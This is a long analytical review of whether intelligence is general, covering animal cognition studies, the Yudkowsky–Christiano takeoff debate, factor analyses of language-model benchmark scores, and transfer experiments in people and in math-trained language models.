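Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled studies of non-human animals in 2020 and found an average correlation of 0.18 between performance on different cognitive tasks. With five tasks, a correlation that low is enough for the first principal component to explain about 34 percent of the variance. It would explain 20 percent even if the tasks were unrelated.

Results for chimpanzees conflict. Herrmann's group reanalyzed its data and found no single general factor in either the chimpanzees or the children. Another team found a general factor in a sample of 99 chimpanzees that did most of the same tasks.

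The evidence for G is stronger. One analysis combined nine kinds of laboratory experiment on 24 groups of primates and found that some groups did consistently better than others. Another used reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species, and found a factor that accounts for 65 percent of the variation. In both analyses, scores rise with brain size. Burkart and colleagues think these results probably reflect real general intelligence, since specialized skills need little brain tissue and each species should have evolved a different set of them.

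Several commentators objected to that inference. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch argued that harmful mutations tend to damage many abilities together, which would produce g even in an animal whose abilities were separate. A larger or better-insulated brain could likewise improve many separate abilities and so produce G. Ruben Arslan and colleagues noted that human test scores also correlate with health and height, so part of the explanation may have nothing to do with thinking. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) objects more broadly that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, which can't justify conclusions about how minds work or evolved.

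The argument about chimpanzees compares species, so g in mice hardly matters to it. G is more relevant because it concerns differences between species, and it suggests that many abilities increased together as primates evolved larger brains. But both primate analyses left humans out, so they can't show whether human abilities continue the same trend or depend on something new.

### Accumulated culture

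The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much of the human advantage to culture that builds up over generations. He argues that individual people aren't nearly clever enough to invent what they need to survive. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that made it safe. Burke and Wills were as intelligent as other people, but they didn't use this method, which no one person had worked out, and both men died.

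Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science as people today, but had nobody to teach it to them. Advanced symbolic knowledge and technology that builds on earlier inventions took thousands of years to develop, through exchanges among many people. Vinding concludes that anyone who attributes the whole gap between humans and other animals to individual brains will expect too much from a comparable improvement in a single machine.

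But culture can't be the whole explanation. MacLean (2016) distinguishes what accumulated culture has done for human thinking from how humans became so cultural. Almost any person can learn some physics from a teacher and no chimpanzee can, so there must be a biological difference. That difference could be in general ability or in a narrower talent for language and imitation, and Herrmann's results favor the narrower talent.

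If the great change was access to a growing store of knowledge, AI can't get the same boost again, because developers already train language models on much of what people have written. Vinding argues more broadly that going from no science to some, or from no cumulative technology to some, can happen only once, and that everything afterward is a matter of degree. He also rejects the idea that the range of human intelligence is so narrow that AI would pass from the least to the most gifted human almost instantly. In chess, computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

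Vinding's argument shows that those particular steps can't recur, but there may be others. A program can copy everything it has learned exactly into thousands of other programs, which no animal can do. More reliable copying can make a large difference. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland on how skills pass from one learner to the next. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, a copy first fails after an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 attempts. At 95 percent the average is 20, and at 99 percent it is 100. Steady improvement in copying can therefore lead to a sudden expansion of culture, so someone who accepts the cultural explanation could still expect jumps.

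### What evolution was selecting for

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that human abilities grew abruptly but thinks this is weak evidence about AI. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge on, even if their group gains a lot. So there may have been simple changes that would have made apes far better at technology but that evolution left unused for millions of years. AI developers try to make their systems useful throughout development, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements earlier and usefulness to rise more smoothly.

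Yudkowsky defended the chimpanzee argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate. He granted that generality should develop somewhat differently when developers aim for it. But he argued that evolution produced humans by adding relatively few genes to an animal whose existing genes had proved useful only for living as an ape, and that the result could master subjects none of its ancestors had faced. He concluded that in some parts of the space of possible minds, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability", whatever evolution was selecting for. He also denied that progress is smooth by default, citing nuclear reactions, which die out when each neutron leads to 0.999 others but grow exponentially at 1.001.

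This is a good reply to anyone who thinks small changes in design can't have large effects. It is less effective against Christiano, who can agree that such changes exist and still expect developers to find weaker versions first. Yudkowsky also says chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the environmental impact. The human impact in that comparison includes everything culture has added since human brains reached their modern size.

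Ngo challenged Christiano's assumption that developers will find important improvements promptly. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. If a missing idea makes computing power more productive, finding it late, when far more computing power is available, would produce a bigger jump. Ngo gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He called both estimates very rough, and working through the debate moved him only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

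Another version of the chimpanzee argument compares evolution with AI training. Evolution was slow, but it produced brains that learn quickly, so training might produce something inside an AI that improves much faster than training can improve it. Pope replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had causes peculiar to evolution. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, because genes don't record it. Culture removed that restriction, but AI training never had it, since each round builds on what the model has already learned.

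### What a single case can support

Christiano also put his argument in terms of probability. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether minds improve smoothly or in jumps as their design improves. Let s be the chance that evolution would produce an abrupt change like the human one even if the underlying progress is smooth. Learning that the change was abrupt can multiply the odds in favor of jumps by at most 1/s. The probability of jumps therefore rises from 50 percent to at most 77 percent if s is 0.3, and to at most 95 percent if s is 0.05. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few contrary cases often don't deserve much prior probability, which amounts to saying that s is low. Animal studies can make the cultural part of Christiano's story more or less plausible, but they don't provide a value for s.

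There is also a selection effect. Only a species that has been through such a change can write about it, so humans would find one in their past whether such changes are common or extremely rare.

Humans prove that cross-domain ability is physically possible, even in a brain that runs on about 20 watts. But we can't tell from a single case how often small changes to a mind have such large effects, or whether another small change could have a similar effect beyond the human level.

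## What the benchmark scores of AI models show

The human species is a single case, but developers have released thousands of AI models, and researchers have run many of them on the same benchmarks. The results look much like Spearman's table of school marks, in that models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming and law. This pattern would appear if AI abilities rise together, as the last step of the self-improvement argument requires, but it would also appear if some models were simply newer, larger or more expensive than others.

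### Models as test-takers

Analysts treat models like people and benchmarks like the tests they take, and look for a few dimensions that capture most of the differences between the models. Factor analysis considers only the variance that benchmarks share. Principal component analysis also includes the variance specific to each benchmark, so the percentages of variance explained under the two techniques are only roughly comparable. With either technique, the main dimension is the general capability factor.

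The size of a dimension is its eigenvalue, which is measured in units of one benchmark's variance. If the main dimension of five benchmarks has an eigenvalue of 4.5, it accounts for 4.5/5, or 90 percent, of the variance. Deciding how many of the smaller dimensions to keep is harder. A simple rule keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, because a smaller one accounts for less variance than a single benchmark does. A stricter method, parallel analysis, keeps a dimension only if it is bigger than nearly all those that turn up in random data of the same shape. The two methods disagree on one of Krakauer's analyses, which covers nine models and six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue is 1.49, so the simple rule would keep that dimension. But when he shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, the second eigenvalue was larger than 1.49 in 65 percent of the shuffles, so parallel analysis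 would drop it.

### The first studies

In the earliest analysis, published in 2023, the cognitive scientist Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. The last covers tasks such as completing sentences. The factors were far from independent. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the three-factor model fitted the data worse than social scientists usually accept. Burnell's group attributed this to the small sample.

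Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with many more models, downloading the scores of 3,862 from the website Hugging Face. Many were near-copies of one another, so they cut the sample to 591 by using a clustering program and then comparing names. On 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, the average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, well above the 40 to 50 percent that is usual for g. They also looked for smaller factors matching the broad abilities in Carroll's hierarchy, but found only one, which mixed reading with specialist knowledge.

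Gignac and a colleague had earlier proposed defining AGI as this kind of positive manifold among AI systems. They reasoned that g appears among people with low scores as well as people with high ones, so an artificial version shouldn't require human-level performance. By that definition, a group of weak programs could have AGI as long as those that did better on one test tended to do better on the others. Ilić and Gignac nevertheless called their factor "artificial general ability", because language models might be showing achievement instead of intelligence, meaning that they had learned the kinds of thing the tests cover and weren't solving new problems. They left that question open and chose the broader term.

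Their sample of 591 models also provides much less independent information than 591 unrelated people would. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that many of the thousands of models on Hugging Face's leaderboard are adaptations of the same few originals.

### Newer models and more varied benchmarks

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in late 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, covers a wider range of tests. The first principal component accounts for about half the variance in scores. The benchmarks with the largest weights on it include graduate-level science questions, programming, research mathematics and computer games, and those weights are all positive and similar in size. Few models had scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with weighted averages from the five most similar models, which may make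 the data look tidier than they are.

Epoch AI has also published the correlations between pairs of benchmarks. The median rank correlation is 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (the same page elsewhere says 15). It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics benchmark therefore predicts how models rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts how they rank on another mathematics benchmark.

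The strongest evidence for a single factor in a large sample comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Haznitrama and colleagues took this as a sign that the usual benchmarks overlap too much and might miss basic mental abilities. They therefore adapted three tests that neuropsychologists give to people. The tests involve solving grid puzzles, finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that can't contain one, and sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks,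 so the old benchmarks already covered most of what the new tests measured.

The picture version of the grid puzzles was an exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the standard average. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, across the six models with scores on both. Visual reasoning may therefore be partly separate from the general capability factor. But with no more than ten models, an observed correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

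Creativity tests show a similar pattern to academic ones. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers 83 models in six creative domains and finds that one factor explains 81.5 percent of the variance. The factor persists after controlling for fluid reasoning, which might mean that creativity is a separate general ability. But fluid reasoning is only one of the ways in which some models are better than others, so this factor could still be largely the same as the general capability factor.

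Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether one number is enough to describe newer models. The data, from a leaderboard as of July 6, 2026, covered 96 configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four benchmarks imitate professional or other multi-step work. The first component accounted for 79 percent of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four work benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores predicted 77 percent of the variance, and three factors predicted 81 percent. This advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. A single number therefore captures most of the differences among these models but probably misses a little.

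### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer examined how the factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks: general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance, and much of that came from newer models being better at everything. When he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed only the deviations from it, the first component accounted for 77 percent.

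He also analyzed each period separately, using four benchmarks. Within a period the models are close in age, so release date matters less.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92 to 64 percent to specialization. In his account, developers at first all relied on bigger models and more data, then took different approaches, such as building models that reason at length before answering. But the 64 percent figure comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis. When he shuffled the scores of seven models so that any correlations were accidental, the first component still reached 64 percent in about one shuffle out of twenty. With four models, chance would produce such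 a figure more often.

A comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, is somewhat better. In it, the share falls from 92 percent in the second period to 77 percent in the third. Krakauer shows that each of these periods has a real general factor, but doesn't show that the difference between them is more than chance. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks, because the remaining differences between models are largely noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. This could weaken the factor even if models weren't specializing.

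His benchmark counts are also inconsistent. In one passage he reports that all 28 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs. Elsewhere he counts eight benchmarks, which form 28 pairs.

Krakauer also concludes that, apart from the general factor, models trade some abilities for others. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks turned negative, and the average was −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce this average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above its general level on one benchmark must therefore be below it on at least one other. Five quantities that always add up to zero and have equal variances have an average correlation of exactly −1/4.

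Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science at 0.59, and school mathematics with programming at 0.53. These correlations suggest that narrower factors exist below the general factor, as they do in people.

### How the factor can arise without a general ability

As with g, several different causes could produce the same correlations. The simplest is progress over time. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Suppose it accounted for 60 percent in all five benchmarks and nothing else connected them. Every pair would correlate at 0.6, and the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 68 percent, of the variance. A large general factor would therefore appear even if each ability had improved for a separate reason.

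Epoch AI warns that the range of model release dates affects how closely benchmarks agree. One benchmark in its comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The rankings of models released within a single year can differ much more from test to test.

Release date doesn't fully explain why benchmark scores correlate, because the deviations in Krakauer's data still correlate at 0.71 on average. But models from the same month also differ in size and cost. Across 19 reasoning and language tasks, Kearns found that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he controlled for model size. Sühr and colleagues suggest that what benchmarks have in common might just be a combination of model size and the amount of training data.

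Training data could link abilities in another way. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. This text includes chemistry, law and computer code, so adding more of it could improve a model in all three subjects, even if learning chemistry doesn't help the model with law.

Finally, developers work on many benchmarks at once. If ten abilities each required completely separate work, and several companies with very different budgets each divided their money evenly among the ten, the richest company's model would be best at all of them. The correlations between the abilities would be close to 1, even though improving one ability would not improve any other.

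Removing the effects of date or size can't settle whether the scores reflect a general ability, because date and size might be what raises that ability. If more training makes a model better at learning and reasoning, which improves every score, removing the effect of training also removes the general ability. Zhu makes this point about release date, which stands in for real progress in data and methods. In Zhu's sample, date accounts for about half the variance in the main factor. Removing it lowers that factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the sample is small enough that the true drop could be zero.

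### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI names two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and models improve at everything because developers pay to improve the many abilities customers want.

AI history has examples of both narrow skill and general ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of fairly ordinary web text, then overtook specialized programs on many language tasks. Present-day benchmark scores would look about the same whether models had a general ability or many separate narrow skills.

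Epoch AI calls the second component in its analysis "Claudiness". It has positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on software work that a model carries out over many steps, and at that time this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This seems to be slight evidence for a contingent world, where abilities that nobody works on lag behind.

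Epoch AI rightly considers this weak evidence. The component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. A small difference between companies is also compatible with a mostly deep world, in which developers' priorities have a small effect on scores beyond that of a large shared ability.

Developers' spending is a better clue. They invest heavily in specialized training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if one ability determined performance on every task. But this is ambiguous, because training on one industry's tasks might help with others. Epoch AI proposes checking whether the general capability factor predicts scores on a very unusual benchmark. However, outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Direct experiments on training avoid this problem.

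In a deep world, self-improving AI systems that made their successors better researchers would also make them better at medicine and diplomacy. In a contingent world, someone would have to work on each field separately. AI systems might do that work themselves, much as Chalmers imagined an AI that knows no medicine building another that does. Abilities would then still rise together, but each would take additional time and resources.

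### Disagreement about the number of factors

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, with labels such as long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number using the simple eigenvalue rule and a target for the total variance explained, and they don't claim that eight is the one correct number. It differs from the numbers in other studies partly because of how many tasks each study used, since five benchmarks can't reveal eight factors.

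| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors kept | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell's group | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of shared variance for the largest |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general and 1 narrower | 66% for the general one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | About 85% for all eight together |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
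| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 1 | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% |

The results also depend on the scale of the scores. Kearns analyzed the same answers from the same models on two scales. With ordinary percentages, one factor dominated, accounting for 72 percent of the shared variance. He stretched the second scale at both ends, so that going from 98 to 99 percent correct counted for more than going from 50 to 51. On that scale no single factor dominated, and the two largest accounted for 41 and 37 percent.

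The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers with a rival method, concludes that factor analysis is the wrong tool for AI. They argue that it works for people because the structure of human abilities changes little over decades and because psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. But new AI models replace old ones every few months. Since factors reflect only differences between models, an ability could appear as a factor in one generation but not in the next, once every model has it. AI researchers also tend to use whatever benchmarks are available, which in Epoch AI's analysis were mostly tests of reasoning and mathematics.

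These are strong objections to treating factors as a list of what AI models can do. The team also argues that models can't have both one to three underlying abilities and a jagged profile of strengths and weaknesses, but this is less convincing. If every model were good with text and poor with images, each would have a jagged profile, but a single factor could still describe how the models differ from one another.

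ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") starts from a fixed list of 18 capabilities, including attention, comprehension, kinds of reasoning and knowledge of various sciences. Experts helped write a scale for each one, and the team rates every test question by how much of each capability it demands. A question about drug doses might demand a lot of medical knowledge, some arithmetic and little else. The team then measures how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises. This gives a profile of the model's capabilities that doesn't depend on how other models performed.

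The team tested on 15 language models whether such profiles can predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had not, the method gave the first a higher probability of success about 80 percent of the time, even for kinds of task that were new to the method. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.

A profile of 18 capabilities is more useful than a general factor for deciding whether to trust a model with a particular job. But people chose the 18 capabilities, so their number isn't a discovery about AI. The team reports that the initial choice of list matters little if one then builds good predictions from it, so successful prediction doesn't prove that models have these 18 separate abilities. The profiles also don't show whether improving one capability would improve the rest.

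### People and models on one scale

Claims that AI has passed or will soon pass human intelligence compare models with people, and a factor calculated only from models can't support such a comparison. Putting both on one scale requires measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues explain it with the equation

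X = α + λξ + ε.

X is the score on one test, and ξ is the ability the test is supposed to measure. λ is how strongly the score depends on that ability, α is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the score, including luck. Strong invariance requires λ and α to be the same in both groups. A weaker form requires only λ to be the same.

Suppose people's scores in mental arithmetic follow 50 + 10ξ, apart from luck, while every model has a built-in calculator and scores 99. A person who scored 99 would have an ability ξ of 4.9, which is far above almost everyone else's if ξ is measured in standard deviations. The same score from a model would provide no information about ξ, because λ is zero for models.

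Personality questionnaires have already failed this test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in human answers. Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used exam, has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. Training a model specially in law could therefore raise its overall score a great deal, but Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that this raised its general intelligence.

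Haznitrama and colleagues' results suggest a similar problem with reasoning tests. In a small trial, nine people solved about 44 percent of grid puzzles made of letters and symbols, while people average 81 percent on the picture version. Models generally did better with text than with pictures. If the text version is harder for people but easier for models, a single ability can't account for both sets of scores.

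The game with hidden tokens gives similar evidence. People made mistakes mostly because they forgot which boxes they had opened, and with a written record of their moves they scored about 0.98 out of 1. GPT-5 always had such a record, but in one condition it scored only 0.63 from pictures alone, compared with 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. Only 11 people took this test, so the exact human figures are uncertain, but the difference between what caused people's errors and what caused GPT-5's is large.

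Researchers ran into the same difficulty in 2026 when they added nine groups of people to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses a model's benchmark scores into one number. The groups ranged from average adults to committees of experts. Most people solve ARC puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. On a single scale, a test-taker with more ability should do better on both. The researchers therefore gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one. This version was much better than the original at predicting scores that were left out when fitting it.

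They named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them. By late August 2026, the leading models compared with people as follows.

| Axis | Typical tests | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, research mathematics | Above every human group |
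| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Reading and general knowledge tests, mostly from before 2024 | Unknown, because nobody ran the leading models on them |

Every model on the science axis since 2023 ranks above the human groups, though no human expert has studied every field the tests cover. The researchers attribute the models' lead more to breadth of recall than to skill at doing science.

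The other placements depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers had scores for only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Without added assumptions, repeated runs of their statistical model produced different sets of axes. They therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and nudged each new release in a family of AI models above the previous one. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, especially in agentic work, and put the leading AI models below average adults in fluid intelligence.

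The method also assumes measurement invariance, which here means that each benchmark draws on the four abilities in the same way for people and for models. This is more believable with four abilities than with one, because a test that is easy for people and hard for models can depend on an ability that models lack. But the index is built without testing this assumption, and a test would require many more people to take the same benchmarks as the models.

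## Experiments on whether improving one ability improves others

The last step of the argument for self-improvement is that as AI systems get better at AI research, they also get better at medicine, engineering and diplomacy. Correlations can't establish this, because they come from comparing people or AI models as they already are. Testing it requires improving one ability without working on the others, and measuring all of them before and after.

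Psychologists have tested for decades whether training people in one ability improves others, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups ran similar experiments on language models. Both fields call improvement on untrained tasks "transfer". It is near transfer if those tasks resemble the trained one and far transfer if they don't.

### Memory training

Working memory seems like a good ability to train because it correlates with fluid intelligence at up to 0.8. In n-back, a common training exercise, people watch a stream of letters and respond whenever the current letter matches the one that appeared, say, three letters earlier. Early studies reported gains in fluid intelligence after a few weeks of memory training, and one set of results led to a company that sold the training. But some of the groups were very small. In one study by Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues, three training groups had 11, 8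 and 7 people, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random.

Larger reviews are much less encouraging. *Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024) pooled 52 comparisons covering 3,737 healthy adults. Training raised scores on unpracticed working memory tasks by 0.18 standard deviations, which would be 2.7 points on an IQ scale. The gain in fluid intelligence was 0.007 standard deviations, or a tenth of an IQ point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

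If working memory's effect on fluid intelligence entirely explained the correlation of 0.8 between them, a gain of 0.18 in working memory should have raised fluid intelligence by about 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.14. The observed gain was a twentieth of that. But the training hardly increased working memory, so this is a weak test of what a large increase would do. People may also have learned tricks, such as grouping letters, that help only with memory tasks.

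Working memory training improves performance less on tasks that are less similar to the training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarizes an earlier review of 87 studies, in which people gained about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or close copies, 0.3 on other working memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on tests of reading, arithmetic, and verbal and nonverbal ability.

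The type of working memory exercise may matter a little. Updating exercises such as n-back make people keep replacing the items they hold in mind, while span exercises mostly make them store and recall items. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that updating practice improved abilities outside working memory by 0.12 standard deviations and span practice by 0.008.

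These results fit some explanations of g better than others. Process overlap theory predicts that improving executive processes will improve many abilities, so its defenders have to say that the exercises didn't improve those processes much. Mutualism predicts little transfer in adults, whose abilities have mostly stopped growing, and more in children. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* describes an experiment on 89 children aged about nine, in which six training sessions improved exact calculation but not estimation. That looks more like transfer between tasks with shared parts than a general improvement, but with only about 30 children in each group, the evidence for either is weak.

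### Schooling and retesting

Schooling raises IQ scores far more than memory exercises do. In a 2018 review of 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that an extra year of education adds 1 to 5 IQ points. Some studies compared people who went to school before and after a law raised the leaving age. Others compared children born just before and after the cutoff date for starting school. So the gain can't come only from clever children staying in school longer.

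The gain may not come from an increase in g, however. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary analyzed 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten varied tests at about 70. The data best fit a model in which education improved particular skills directly, instead of raising g and thereby everything else. Schools teach reading, arithmetic and many other subjects separately, so a broad gain from schooling doesn't require far transfer.

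People score higher on an IQ test the second time they take it. To find out whether such gains reflect g, te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, combined 64 studies with 26,990 people. They correlated the g loading of each subtest with the average gain on it. The correlation was −1.00, meaning that people gained most on the subtests least related to g. They concluded that the gains contained no g.

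That conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation. Suppose that people's g really rises by 0.2 standard deviations between two sittings, and that they also get used to the individual subtests.

| g loading of subtest | Gain from higher g | Gain from familiarity | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

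The loadings and the total gains correlate at exactly −1, although g rose by the equivalent of 3 IQ points. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee made a similar criticism of the method in 2005, pointing out that influences on narrower skills can hide a strong relation with g. A better method is to fit a factor model to both sittings and check whether a change in g could have produced the pattern of gains.

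Even so, te Nijenhuis and colleagues were probably right about retesting. Few people would expect an hour spent taking a test to make anyone more intelligent. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018) reviewed data from 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third sitting, as one would expect if people were only getting used to the test.

### Training language models on mathematics

Experiments on AI can be cleaner than any of these, because researchers can copy a model, train only the copy, and compare it with the original. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, using only mathematics problems. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, in this case from a larger model. They trained another by reinforcement learning,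 in which the model wrote its own solutions and became more likely to repeat whatever had led to a correct answer.

Both methods made the model much better at mathematics. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the original scored 13 percent, the best imitating copy 52 percent and the reinforcement learning copy 56 percent. The reinforcement learning copy also rose from 30 to 41 percent in programming and from 43 to 58 percent in graduate-level science. The imitating copy improved in science too, but it fell from 30 to 22 percent in programming and from 69 to 42 percent in following instructions.

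Huan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalizes well. They measured this by dividing the average proportional gain on other reasoning tests by the average proportional gain in mathematics. The resulting index was about 80 percent for the copy trained with reinforcement learning, but it falls to about 15 percent without one planning test, ACPBench, on which that copy's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent.

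The starting score of 10.7 is also doubtful. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 percent for the same original model on the same test. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from learning to format answers so that the scoring program accepts them, much as people gain points by getting used to a test.

Cheng and colleagues also nearly repeated the whole experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems from the earlier study, then gave both models four tests of mathematics and fourteen of other abilities. The table gives changes in percentage points.

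| Test | Qwen, reinforcement learning | Qwen, imitation | Gemma, reinforcement learning | Gemma, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 4 mathematics tests | +12.1 | +26.4 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +5.9 | −10.6 | +0.3 | −21.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | +4.9 | +13.7 | −2.2 | −5.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +11.8 | +7.5 | −4.3 | −19.7 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | −8.2 | −26.8 | +9.3 | −34.0 |
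| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | +41.8 | −10.2 | +26.3 | −50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −6.6 | −44.2 | −1.2 | −45.4 |
| Average of all 14 other tests | +3.4 | −16.0 | +0.9 | −26.0 |

With reinforcement learning, Qwen improved on eight of the fourteen other tests and got worse on six. Its average gain was 3.4 points, but only 0.5 without the conversation test. That test scores answers by how closely their wording matches a reference answer, so a model can gain by being brief. Gemma improved on four tests and got worse on ten, but it also learned little mathematics, so there wasn't much to transfer. Qwen lost 6.6 points on following instructions, whereas Huan and colleagues had found a gain of 0.8, so even the direction of far transfer can differ between two similar experiments.

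The losses from imitation also come partly from the format of the answers. Both imitating models scored zero on a test of science questions and on one about detecting made-up statements. A model that guessed would probably do better, so these models had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. They might recover with a little retraining, but the training in mathematics hadn't made them more capable overall.

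Other experiments had similar results. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports steady gains on new mathematics problems, marginal gains in programming and science, and, for larger models, losses on logic puzzles. According to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), models trained on mathematics lose less ability with reinforcement learning than with imitation, but gain little outside mathematics.

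Transfer between closely related subjects is easier to find. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems used to train Qwen, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 33 to 46 percent. They trained only one model on each mixture, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but all four mathematics scores were higher.

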